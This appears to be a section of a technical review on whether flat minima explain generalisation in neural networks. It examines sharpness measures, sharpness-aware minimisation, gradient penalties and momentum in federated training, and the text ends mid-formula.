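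The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit that predicts w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Suppose the only training point is x = 1 with the right answer 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit this point perfectly, and the sharpness at those weights is w₁² + w₂².

| α | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction at x = 3 | Prediction at x = −2 | Sharpness | Adaptive sharpness | Relative flatness |
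|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 100.01 | 2 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same function, so they have the same test loss on any data, but their sharpness differs by a factor of 50. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in such a network, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily high sharpness. In deeper networks, the same trick can raise many Hessian eigenvalues at once.

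Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness fails in the opposite way. Because α can take any positive value, the connected region of almost equal loss around every minimum of a ReLU network with non-zero layers has infinite volume, so all such minima count as equally flat.

Other ways of parameterising a network also allow sharpness to fall without limit. Weight normalisation, for example, expresses each weight vector as a length times a direction, s × v/‖v‖. Doubling v leaves the network's output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by four.

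The objection rules out the claim that high sharpness by itself causes poor generalisation, but it does not show that sharpness is useless for comparing networks that ordinary training produces. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, call the rescaled networks artificial because SGD would probably not reach them. The small example supports this, since gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant and a run that starts with two weights of similar size will therefore not end at 10 and 0.1.

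### Measures that ignore rescaling

The main reply to Dinh and colleagues was to define sharpness relative to the size of the parameters. Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in the loss when each parameter can change by at most a fixed fraction ρ of its own size. If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the allowed change also becomes ten times as large, so adaptive sharpness stays the same. Close to a minimum, one version equals ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each entry Hᵢⱼ has been multiplied by |wᵢwⱼ|. This eigenvalue is 2 in every row of the table above.

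Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies a similar correction to the last layer only. It multiplies the curvature for the last layer's weights by the products of those weights. In the example, the result is w₂² × w₁², which is always 1. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

Even with these corrections, sharpness can change when a network's predictions do not. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, point out that with cross-entropy loss, adaptive sharpness shrinks towards zero as a network becomes more confident. For example, a model with one weight w might give an input x the score z = wx and have the loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Doubling w raises a score of 5 to 10 without changing any predicted label, but the size-adjusted curvature falls from 0.166 to 0.0045.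 Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing the network's output scores by their spread.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow more ways to change the parameters without changing the function. Their attention layers depend on two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the transposed inverse of A leaves this product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness stays the same if A only multiplies W_Q by a single number, but generally changes if A mixes the columns of W_Q. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers need sharpness measures defined on a quotient space, where all parameter settings related by such a symmetry count as a single point.

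Similar constructions exist for simpler networks. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) works with two symmetries, rescaling and reordering the hidden units. Only rescaling affects sharpness, because reordering relabels the parameters without changing the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

### Changing sharpness and accuracy separately

Kaur and colleagues looked for ordinary training choices that change sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, without the expected change in test accuracy. In most experiments, they trained a VGG-11 image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy. For the dropout experiments, they used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

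| Change in training | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and proportionally larger batches | Falls | About the same |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Adding batch normalisation | About the same at most learning rates | Lower at small learning rates, higher at large ones |

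The learning-rate results are the most relevant to momentum. With batches of 100, a higher learning rate gave flatter and more accurate networks, as the flat-minimum explanation predicts. With batches of 5,000, sharpness stayed close to the stability limit of 2/η, so it kept falling as the learning rate rose, but accuracy stopped improving beyond some point. If lower sharpness itself improved accuracy, it should have done so at both batch sizes.

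Kaur and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch networks with similar sharpness and found that the small-batch networks were still much more accurate. They made this comparison because the small-batch networks were flatter overall, so sharpness might have mattered only once it was low enough.

The third row of the table shows another way to isolate the effect, which is to scale the learning rate and batch size together, for instance from 0.005 with batches of 100 to 0.025 with batches of 500. This is known to leave accuracy roughly unchanged when batches are small, but sharpness still fell. The result also held in a second architecture, a ResNet without batch normalisation.

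Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to the largest eigenvalue and note that other measures, such as the sum of all eigenvalues, could behave differently. Their results also depend on the architecture. With batch normalisation, higher learning rates improved accuracy even with large batches.

These experiments weaken the common inference that momentum raises accuracy by lowering sharpness. With small batches and an unchanged learning rate, momentum raises the effective learning rate, which by itself should lower sharpness and, over some range of values, raise accuracy. Seeing both changes in a momentum run is therefore not evidence that the lower sharpness caused the higher accuracy.

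### Tests on larger and newer networks

Most of the early evidence came from convolutional networks on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test accuracy for transformers, on larger datasets and in fine-tuning, where training continues from an existing model. They compared only networks with the same architecture and the same training examples, so all the minima in a comparison lay in the same loss landscape. In their results, a positive correlation means flatter networks have lower test error.

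The first group was 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and augmentation. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, differences large enough for a useful measure to detect. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Without the correction for output scale, the flattest models tended to have the highest errors.

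Across 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained on pictures and their captions and then fine-tuned on images, sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ImageNet. On altered or unusual images, such as sketches, flatter models were consistently worse. The learning rate may explain this. Higher rates during fine-tuning led to flatter minima but also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, which made it less robust.

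The language test used 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, so differences in training settings could not produce a misleading correlation. They all did about equally well on sentence pairs like those in training, but on one set of unusual pairs their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

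Large networks often stop well short of a minimum, where slopes as well as curvature affect the measured sharpness. To exclude such networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, all using SGD with momentum, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks were clearly more accurate. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. For vision transformers, the correlation was weak even among networks with the same augmentation settings, and it reached −0.68 without the correction for output scale.

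These results are compatible because augmentation changes accuracy a lot without changing sharpness in the matching direction. Within one group, sharpness mainly follows the learning rate, which also affects accuracy. A momentum experiment usually holds the architecture, data and augmentation fixed, so it resembles a comparison within a group, where flatness has predicted accuracy best. But flatness and accuracy may be linked there only because both depend on the learning rate.

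### Why no single measure works everywhere

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give an example in which the right sharpness measure depends on the data. In a linear diagonal network, each coefficient β is a product uv. One can choose the scaling in adaptive sharpness so that average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value.

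Average-case and worst-case sharpness rank the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) differently. Average-case sharpness is 1 for the sparse solution and 2 for the even one, so the sparse solution is flatter by that measure. Worst-case sharpness is 1 for the sparse solution and 0.5 for the even one, which reverses the ranking. Average-case sharpness is the better guide if the true relationship involves one input, and worst-case sharpness is better if it involves all the inputs equally.

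In one experiment, 200 networks were trained on a problem with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero. Even the sharpness measure that suited the problem had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test loss. For a real image classifier, nobody knows in advance which measure would suit the data.

A measure can also be unreliable even if it is invariant to rescaling. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, studied the path norm, a measure of weight size that does not change when layers are rescaled as in the ReLU example. For a ResNet-50 trained on small subsets of Fashion-MNIST, switching from SGD with momentum to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 but barely changed the test error. Their main tests concern norms and PAC-Bayes measures, not Hessian sharpness, but Kaur and colleagues report that *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*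 found a similar failure for a measure close to the largest eigenvalue. That measure's correlation with generalisation broke down when Adam replaced SGD.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled the question. Several new sharpness measures correlate with generalisation in the papers that propose them. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses an entropy to measure the spread of the Hessian's eigenvalues and reports a strong correlation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance by how much the network's predictions change instead of how much its parameters do. It describes the resulting sharpness as a reliable predictor across batch sizes, learning rates and optimisers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but also reports that the relationship does not hold consistently across learning rates on CIFAR-10.

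The largest eigenvalue also has some support. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a formula that closely tracks it and finds an association with test scores. About 90% of the minima and other critical points in that study had low values, so the association rests largely on a small group of very sharp outliers. Such outliers may be worth avoiding even if sharpness cannot rank the remaining points by test score.

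A practical test is to use sharpness to choose which version of a network to keep. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) did this for a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on one image collection and tested on another. Choosing the version with the lowest top Hessian eigenvalue gave accuracies of 55.4% and 56.4%. Another Hessian-based criterion gave 56.9% and 56.8%, with versions from much earlier in training.

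*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) most directly challenges the claim that flatter minima predict better test accuracy. It compares ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers trained with and without weight decay, augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, using the same random seeds for each comparison. The regularised networks often generalised better and often ended at sharper minima, even as measured by relative flatness and another metric designed to ignore rescaling.

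Their explanation is that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. They moved the two classes in a synthetic task closer together, which forced the networks to draw a tighter boundary between them. Sharpness rose, although the networks still classified new points perfectly. On this view, a sharp minimum can mean either that a network has memorised its data or that it has learned a precise rule.

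A simpler explanation for part of the result may be how confident the networks are. Weight decay and augmentation keep a network from becoming extremely confident on its training images, and under cross-entropy loss, lower confidence usually means higher curvature. An unregularised network could therefore look flat mainly because it is overconfident.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatness was associated with a smaller generalisation gap among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation. This matches the pattern Andriushchenko and colleagues saw for ResNets, in which a trend within one group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

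For transformers, the theory is more developed than the measurements. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) develops a PAC-Bayes account that weighs sharpness against the size of the parameters, and bounds the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a specific small transformer. The BERT results are a reason not to assume that such a bound will rank real language models correctly.

### Smoothness in the inputs

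Flat minima might generalise better because flatness makes the network smooth in its inputs, so that similar images get similar outputs. If a new image is close to a training image with the same label, a smooth network that classifies the training image correctly is likely to classify the new one correctly too.

In 2021 Chao Ma and Lexing Ying linked the two kinds of smoothness through the network's first layer, where the weights W multiply the input x directly. Let F be the network's output and s its gradient with respect to Wx. The gradient of F with respect to W then has length ‖s‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀs, whose length is at most ‖W‖‖s‖. Combining the two gives

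‖∇ₓF‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × ‖∇_W F‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch an input. For a network that fits its data perfectly under half the squared error, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is the average squared length of the gradient of F with respect to all the parameters. A flat minimum therefore limits the network's sensitivity to its inputs, at least at the training examples.

A larger w raises the limit through the factor ‖W‖, so the model that predicts wx can become more sensitive to x without becoming sharper. In the ReLU example, the right-hand side at x = 1 is w₁w₂, which is 1 for every α and equals the true slope. Sharpness ranges from 2 to 100, so the slope can be determined from curvature and weight size together but not from sharpness alone. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) applies this reasoning by removing the symmetries first, and proves links from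 the corrected flatness to input smoothness and generalisation.

Dinh and colleagues note that input smoothness also depends on how the inputs are represented. If pixel values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1 and the first layer's weights are multiplied by 255 to compensate, the predictions stay the same but the slope becomes 255 times as large. Distance between images is also a poor guide to their similarity, because shifting an image by a few pixels can put it far from the original.

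A network's input Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is hard to calculate exactly. The steepest slope found at any data point gives a lower bound. The most that a layer can stretch its input is called its spectral norm, and for ReLU networks the product of the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound, but this can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies two signals by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the upper bound is 100, although the two layers together leave positive signals unchanged.

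This looseness may help explain a surprising result from Jiang and colleagues, who found that a generalisation measure built from the product of spectral norms had a correlation of −0.537 with the generalisation gap. Networks with higher values therefore tended to generalise better. Much of the effect came from depth, since adding layers changes the product. The result is evidence against using the product to predict generalisation, but it does not show that networks with a lower true Lipschitz constant generalise worse.

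Lowering the spectral norms seems to improve generalisation. According to Zhang and Louis, earlier work shows that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant often improves results on new data. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) penalised large spectral norms and also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue of DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100. Without regularisation, larger batches gave sharper minima, as Keskar and colleagues had found. The regularised networks generalised better but tended to have larger eigenvalues. A penalty meant to make a network smoother in its inputs can therefore improve generalisation while leaving the training loss sharper in the parameters.

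## What happens when training is made to seek smoothness directly

If smoothness itself improves results on new data, training methods that seek it should raise test accuracy, and the methods that increase smoothness most should raise accuracy most. Experiments on image classifiers support the first prediction. The second has much less support, partly because some of the main studies reported accuracy and smoothness for different networks.

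### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known of these methods, SAM. Ordinary training minimises the loss f(w) at the current parameters. SAM instead minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

max f(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the highest nearby point exactly would be too expensive, so SAM assumes that it lies straight uphill. Each update has four steps:

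1. Calculate the gradient g on the current batch.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Calculate the gradient g′ at that point, on the same batch.
4. Return to w and take the step w ← w − ηg′.

The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of training. Any optimiser can use g′ in place of g, including heavy-ball momentum.

The toy valley ½u²v², whose floor has sharpness u², shows how SAM lowers sharpness. Near the floor, the slope in the u direction is almost zero, so gradient descent barely changes u. SAM measures that slope a distance ρ up the side of the valley, where it is about uρ². With u = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the slope is 0.025, so u keeps falling and the sharpness falls with it. SAM can therefore keep reducing sharpness after the network fits its data, when the hidden penalty on steep gradients fades out.

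Foret and colleagues allowed for SAM's extra computation in their CIFAR experiments by giving the runs without SAM up to twice as many passes through the data and reporting the best score from those runs. The table shows test errors in per cent. The ImageNet rows compare SAM after 200 passes with the best standard run of up to 400 passes.

| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
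| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100, basic augmentation | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100, heavy regularisation | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3 | 18.5 |

These were large gains for 2020. In the two PyramidNet rows, SAM cut the error by 5.1 points with basic augmentation but by only 0.3 points with stronger augmentation and random disturbances inside the network's layers, which suggests that its benefit overlaps with that of other regularisers. The largest gain came when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong. SAM then raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 26.2% to 77.9%.

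SAM also lowered sharpness. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. This network isn't in the table, so the drop in sharpness can't be matched to any of the accuracy gains reported there.

The theory behind SAM does not show how much of the gain comes from flatness. Foret and colleagues' bound on the test loss holds for any parameters, however they were found, and it does not guarantee a smaller value for SAM's network than for SGD's. Wang and Choromanska accordingly list SAM as having only empirical support for better generalisation.

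### SAM in language models

Recent results on language models look different. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 20 million to 150 million parameters with either AdamW or SAM, on the same amount of text. The SAM models had similar or slightly worse loss on held-out text, even though each SAM step took about twice as much computation.

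SAM's advantage appeared only when the researchers changed the parameters after the initial training. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code, which raised the loss on the original kind of text. When compared at the same loss on code, the AdamW model's loss on that text had risen by 0.5 and the SAM model's by 0.1. The SAM models' performance also fell less when the researchers compressed each parameter to four bits.

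Slower learning does not explain the difference, because SAM models still forgot less than AdamW models that had the same loss before fine-tuning.

The pattern held in OLMo-2-1B, an existing model with about a billion parameters. Watts and colleagues continued its training on 50 billion tokens (word fragments), with and without SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). But its score fell 31% less than the other version's after fine-tuning on mathematics problems from MetaMath, and 40% less after four-bit compression. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a collection of text about music.

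Forgetting is linked fairly directly to curvature. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ from a point where the gradient is close to zero, the original loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Watts and colleagues measured the curvature along Δ in the 60-million-parameter models and found it consistently lower with SAM. The formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. Higher learning rates during the original training also lowered this curvature and reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse.

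This is good evidence that flatness protects a network whose parameters are about to change. But the usual claim about momentum concerns accuracy on new data with the parameters fixed, and SAM did not improve that accuracy for these models.

### Gradient penalties

A more direct way to seek smoothness is to add the length of the gradient to the loss. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimise

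f(w) + λ‖∇f(w)‖

Their reasoning is that shorter gradients mean a smaller Lipschitz constant M in the neighbourhood, and that a small M describes a flat region. The gradient of the penalty is λH∇f/‖∇f‖, which they estimate from the same two gradients that SAM uses. With g′ measured a distance r uphill, the update follows

(1 − α)g + αg′, where α = λ/r

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training and setting it to 1 gives SAM, so SAM is a gradient penalty whose strength equals its radius.

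The best results came at an α of about 0.7 or 0.8. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the test error was 18.99% with ordinary training, 16.53% with SAM and 16.02% with the tuned penalty. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figures were 23.64%, 23.16% and 22.87%. The penalty had one more setting to tune than SAM, which may explain some of its lead.

Zhao and colleagues also tried penalties stronger than SAM's, with α between 1.1 and 2, and tracked gradient length and test error. The gradients shrank almost to zero, and the test error rose as soon as they began to shrink quickly. The final errors differed between runs even though all the gradients had nearly vanished, so accuracy does not improve in proportion to the reduction in gradient length. At α = 2 the gradient collapsed right at the start, so that network had probably stopped learning and would be flat but useless, like a network with a switched-off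 layer.

The second gradient takes a lot of compute, so *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) penalises only a few layers, which it selects during training. The method assumes that some layers matter more than others for generalisation.

### Filtering the loss and averaging the weights

*Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) introduces LPF-SGD, which replaces SAM's worst nearby loss with the average loss over random Gaussian displacements. It estimates the gradient of this average from the gradients at several displaced points. Averaging raises sharp bowls more than wide ones, but does not widen them. With displacements of standard deviation 0.1, a bowl of curvature 4 rises by 0.02 and one of curvature 400 rises by 2. Bisla and colleagues report higher accuracy with LPF-SGD than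 with SGD or SAM.

They chose this filter after training 2,916 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and comparing ten sharpness measures. When they varied only the momentum factor, using values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, flatter networks nearly always had the smaller generalisation gap. The rank correlation with the gap was 0.990 for the filtered loss and 0.882 for the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

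This apparently strong support for the flatness explanation of momentum could be a learning-rate effect. The comparisons held the learning rate fixed, so with standard heavy-ball momentum, the runs at β = 0.9 had ten times the effective learning rate of the runs without momentum. Varying the learning rate alone gave a correlation of 0.867 for the filtered loss.

Wang and Choromanska group SmoothOut, the version with uniform displacements, with methods for distributed training on very large batches. These methods also average the parameters of several workers.

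Weight averaging, which Pavel Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the mean of the parameters at many points along a training run without changing the loss function or the gradients. Foret and colleagues credit it with finding flatter minima that can generalise better. It can also help without any change in flatness. For example, if a parameter bounces between 0.1 and −0.1 in a quadratic bowl centred at 0, the average is 0, where the loss is lower and the curvature is the same.

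The table sets out what each method is meant to lower and what researchers measured.

| Method | Intended to lower | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | Sharpness | Largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from about 24 to 1.0 (Foret and colleagues) |
| Gradient penalty | M near the solution | Gradient length during training (Zhao and colleagues) |
| LPF-SGD | L of the averaged loss, and average curvature | Ten sharpness measures on ordinarily trained networks (Bisla and colleagues) |
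| SmoothOut | L of the averaged loss | An upper bound from theory (Wang and Choromanska) |
| Weight averaging | Sharpness, indirectly | Hessian eigenvalues, in federated training that also used SAM (Caldarola, Caputo and Ciccone (2022), in *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima*) |

### Flat networks that fail on new data

Correlational studies have shown that sharp networks can generalise well. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest networks always generalise well. They defined sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and studied small networks with one hidden layer on an artificial task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. In the experiments, d was 30 and the training set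 had 100 examples out of about a billion possible inputs.

Whether the lowest possible sharpness guaranteed good generalisation depended on whether the network had biases. Hidden units often have a bias, an adjustable threshold that their input must pass before they switch on. Wen and colleagues proved that, without biases, every network with the lowest possible sharpness generalises well, given enough examples. Training with SAM produced such a network, which made no errors on the test set.

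When networks have biases, some of the flattest ones only memorise their training data. The training inputs are corners of a cube, so a unit whose bias sets the right threshold can respond to one corner and no others. A network with one such unit per training example gives the right answer on all 100 examples and outputs zero for every other input. This construction fails without biases, because each unit then responds to about half of all inputs.

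The memoriser is exactly as flat as a good solution. With the squared error used here, the sum of the eigenvalues at a perfect fit is twice the average of ‖∇F‖², where ∇F is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. For this task, any network with biases that gives the right answer has ‖∇F‖² of at least 2√(d+1), so the lowest possible sharpness at d = 30 is about 22.3. Both the memoriser and a network with four active units that has learned the rule and makes no errors have this sharpness.

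In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, but did much worse on new data. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. The same thing happened with a smooth alternative to ReLU units. Wen and colleagues note that SAM came close to the lowest possible sharpness wherever they could calculate it, so a lack of flatness does not explain its poor results.

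They then added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed overall length. The flattest networks again included some that only memorised the training data and some that generalised perfectly, but this time SAM generalised almost perfectly. It also did so when the researchers capped the size of the first layer's weights, which stopped SAM from lowering sharpness simply by enlarging them. Sharpness cannot explain why SAM reached a network that generalised rather than an equally flat one that memorised, so something else about the path it took must have led it there.

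A further variant, with simplified batch normalisation, gives some idea of how flatness can help. After training with SAM, the network had learned which two inputs were relevant. Its first-layer weights had a combined size of about 42.5 for each of those inputs and at most 5.65 for any other.

These results come from two-layer networks trained on an invented task, so they do not show how often real networks end up in flat regions that generalise badly. They do refute the general claim that lower sharpness is enough to ensure good generalisation.

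### Matching SGD without random batches

Plain SGD behaves as if it penalised large gradients on each batch, so an explicit penalty might replace the randomness that produces this effect. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. The table shows accuracy on held-out images as they added each change to the training.

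| Training | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Penalty added and learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| Same, with the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Most of the initial gap came from optimisation, and longer training and clipping closed that part. The clipped run reached about the same training loss as SGD, so the remaining deficit of almost two points was a difference in generalisation. The penalty removed this deficit.

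Geiping and colleagues calculated the penalty by dividing the images into fixed blocks of 128, and later of 32. To the loss they added η/4 times the average squared length of the blocks' gradients, the theoretical form of SGD's hidden penalty. At the original learning rate, the penalty on blocks of 128 raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%, so the full gain needed both the penalty and the higher learning rate.

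The full-batch runs in the table still used random alterations of the images. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%. Random batches are therefore unnecessary for high accuracy on this task, though in ordinary SGD their noise may be what produces the penalty. Adding the explicit penalty to SGD barely changed accuracy, at 95.81%, which is consistent with SGD already having most of the benefit.

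The evidence about flatness is weaker. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along one random direction and found a wider valley after adding clipping and the penalty, but a single random direction can miss the few directions in which a network's loss curves most.

Besides curvature, the penalty measures how much the gradients of different blocks of examples disagree. At a minimum of the full training loss, it vanishes only if every block's gradient is also zero. This condition is stricter for smaller blocks.

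SAM shows a similar dependence on group size. Foret and colleagues found that it worked better when they calculated the uphill move separately for smaller groups of examples, although their theorem concerns the full training set. Geiping and colleagues applied SAM to the full batch and got 68.77% accuracy, compared with 87.36% for the same schedule without it. The results varied by about 18 points between runs, so unstable training may partly explain the gap. If the flatness of the overall training loss were what mattered, the full-batch version should have worked best. A flatness explanation based on small groups is still defensible, but the usual claim about momentum refers to the overall loss.

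### What interventions can show about momentum

These experiments all test whether smoothness improves accuracy, and none of them shows that momentum makes the solution smoother. Even when accuracy improves, flatness may not be the cause, because the methods can also change which inputs a network relies on, how much its examples agree and how readily it memorises wrong labels.

Geiping and colleagues used Nesterov momentum of 0.9 in every run, including the SGD baseline, so their results can't show what momentum contributes. The results do suggest a limit to the hidden-penalty argument, because the clipped full-batch run fell almost two points short of SGD even with momentum. Any implicit penalty from momentum in that run was therefore not enough to replace the explicit one.

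Foret and colleagues likewise used momentum of 0.9 in their ImageNet runs, both with and without SAM, so SAM's gains there were in addition to any benefit from momentum.

A more informative experiment would train networks with and without momentum at the same effective learning rate, then repeat both runs with SAM. If momentum helps only by lowering sharpness, its benefit should shrink once SAM has lowered sharpness in both runs. An unchanged benefit would count against the flatness explanation, but a smaller one would be harder to interpret, since SAM's gain on PyramidNet shrank from 5.1 points to 0.3 when other regularisers were present.

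## Momentum in the local optimisers of distributed training

When many machines train one network together, momentum can act on each machine's steps, on their combined step, or on both. Each machine's data have their own loss landscape, so a method could find flat regions of every separate landscape and still miss those of the average loss, which is what matters for the final network.

Exchanging parameters is slow in federated learning, so each worker takes several steps on its own private data before a central server averages the results. Local SGD is the same procedure without the privacy constraint, usually on machines that hold random shares of one dataset. In federated learning, the workers' data can differ greatly, and often only some workers take part in each round.

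### One round with each kind of momentum

The standard method without momentum is federated averaging (FedAvg). One round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current parameters w to the selected workers.
2. Each worker i starts from w and takes K steps wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηgᵢ on batches of its own data.
3. Each worker sends back its total change, dᵢ = w − wᵢ.
4. The server averages these changes to get d, and sets w ← w − d.

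Worker momentum changes only the second step, where each worker makes heavy-ball updates with its own running sum. If the sum restarts at zero every round, it has only K steps to build up. With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, five local steps take a worker 2.6 times as far as plain SGD would, and 50 steps take it 8.2 times as far, so the effective learning rate depends on K. A worker could instead keep its sum between rounds, but if the server picks 10 of 100 workers each time, the sum will be ten rounds old on average when the worker next uses it.

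Server momentum leaves the workers' steps alone and alters the fourth step:

m ← βm + νd, then w ← w − m

*Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this rule for a general ν. Setting ν to 1 gives the heavy-ball form, known as FedAvgM, and setting it to 1 − β gives the normalised form. With ν = 1 and β = 0.9, the server's steps eventually become ten times as long as FedAvg's if the workers keep sending the same average change.

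In the third arrangement, the server keeps the momentum and also sends it to the workers. FedCM, one of the methods that Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Fast and Flat Federated Learning Method*, test, works this way. The server sends w together with Δ, an estimate of the average gradient from the previous round, and each worker takes K steps of the form

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η[αgᵢ + (1 − α)Δ]

The server then averages the changes as in FedAvg and sets Δ to d/(ηK). The new Δ equals αḡ + (1 − α)Δ, where ḡ is the average of all the gradients in the round. This is the normalised form of momentum with β = 1 − α, so the usual α = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.9.

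Global momentum also keeps the workers closer together. Every worker adds the same Δ, so their steps differ only through αgᵢ. When α = 0.1, these differences are a tenth as large as in FedAvg with the same gradients and learning rate. Sun and Tao (2026) derive this scaling for a related method in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*. Reducing FedAvg's local learning rate to a tenth would shrink the differences by the same factor, but the averaged model would then move a tenth as fast.

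### Flat for each worker, sharp for the average

At any point, the average loss is no sharper than the workers' losses are on average, because its Hessian is the average of theirs. But each worker optimises for flatness around its own final parameters, which differ from those of the averaged model.

Suppose two workers have the one-parameter losses (w + 1)⁴ and (w − 1)⁴. Each loss has zero curvature at its minimum. The average of the two minima is w = 0, where the average loss, w⁴ + 6w² + 1, has a curvature of 12. If the minima were at −0.1 and 0.1 instead, the curvature at the average would be 0.12.

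Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Local and Global Flatness for Federated Learning*, measure this separation with what they call the flatness distance, the average of

‖wᵢ − w̄‖²

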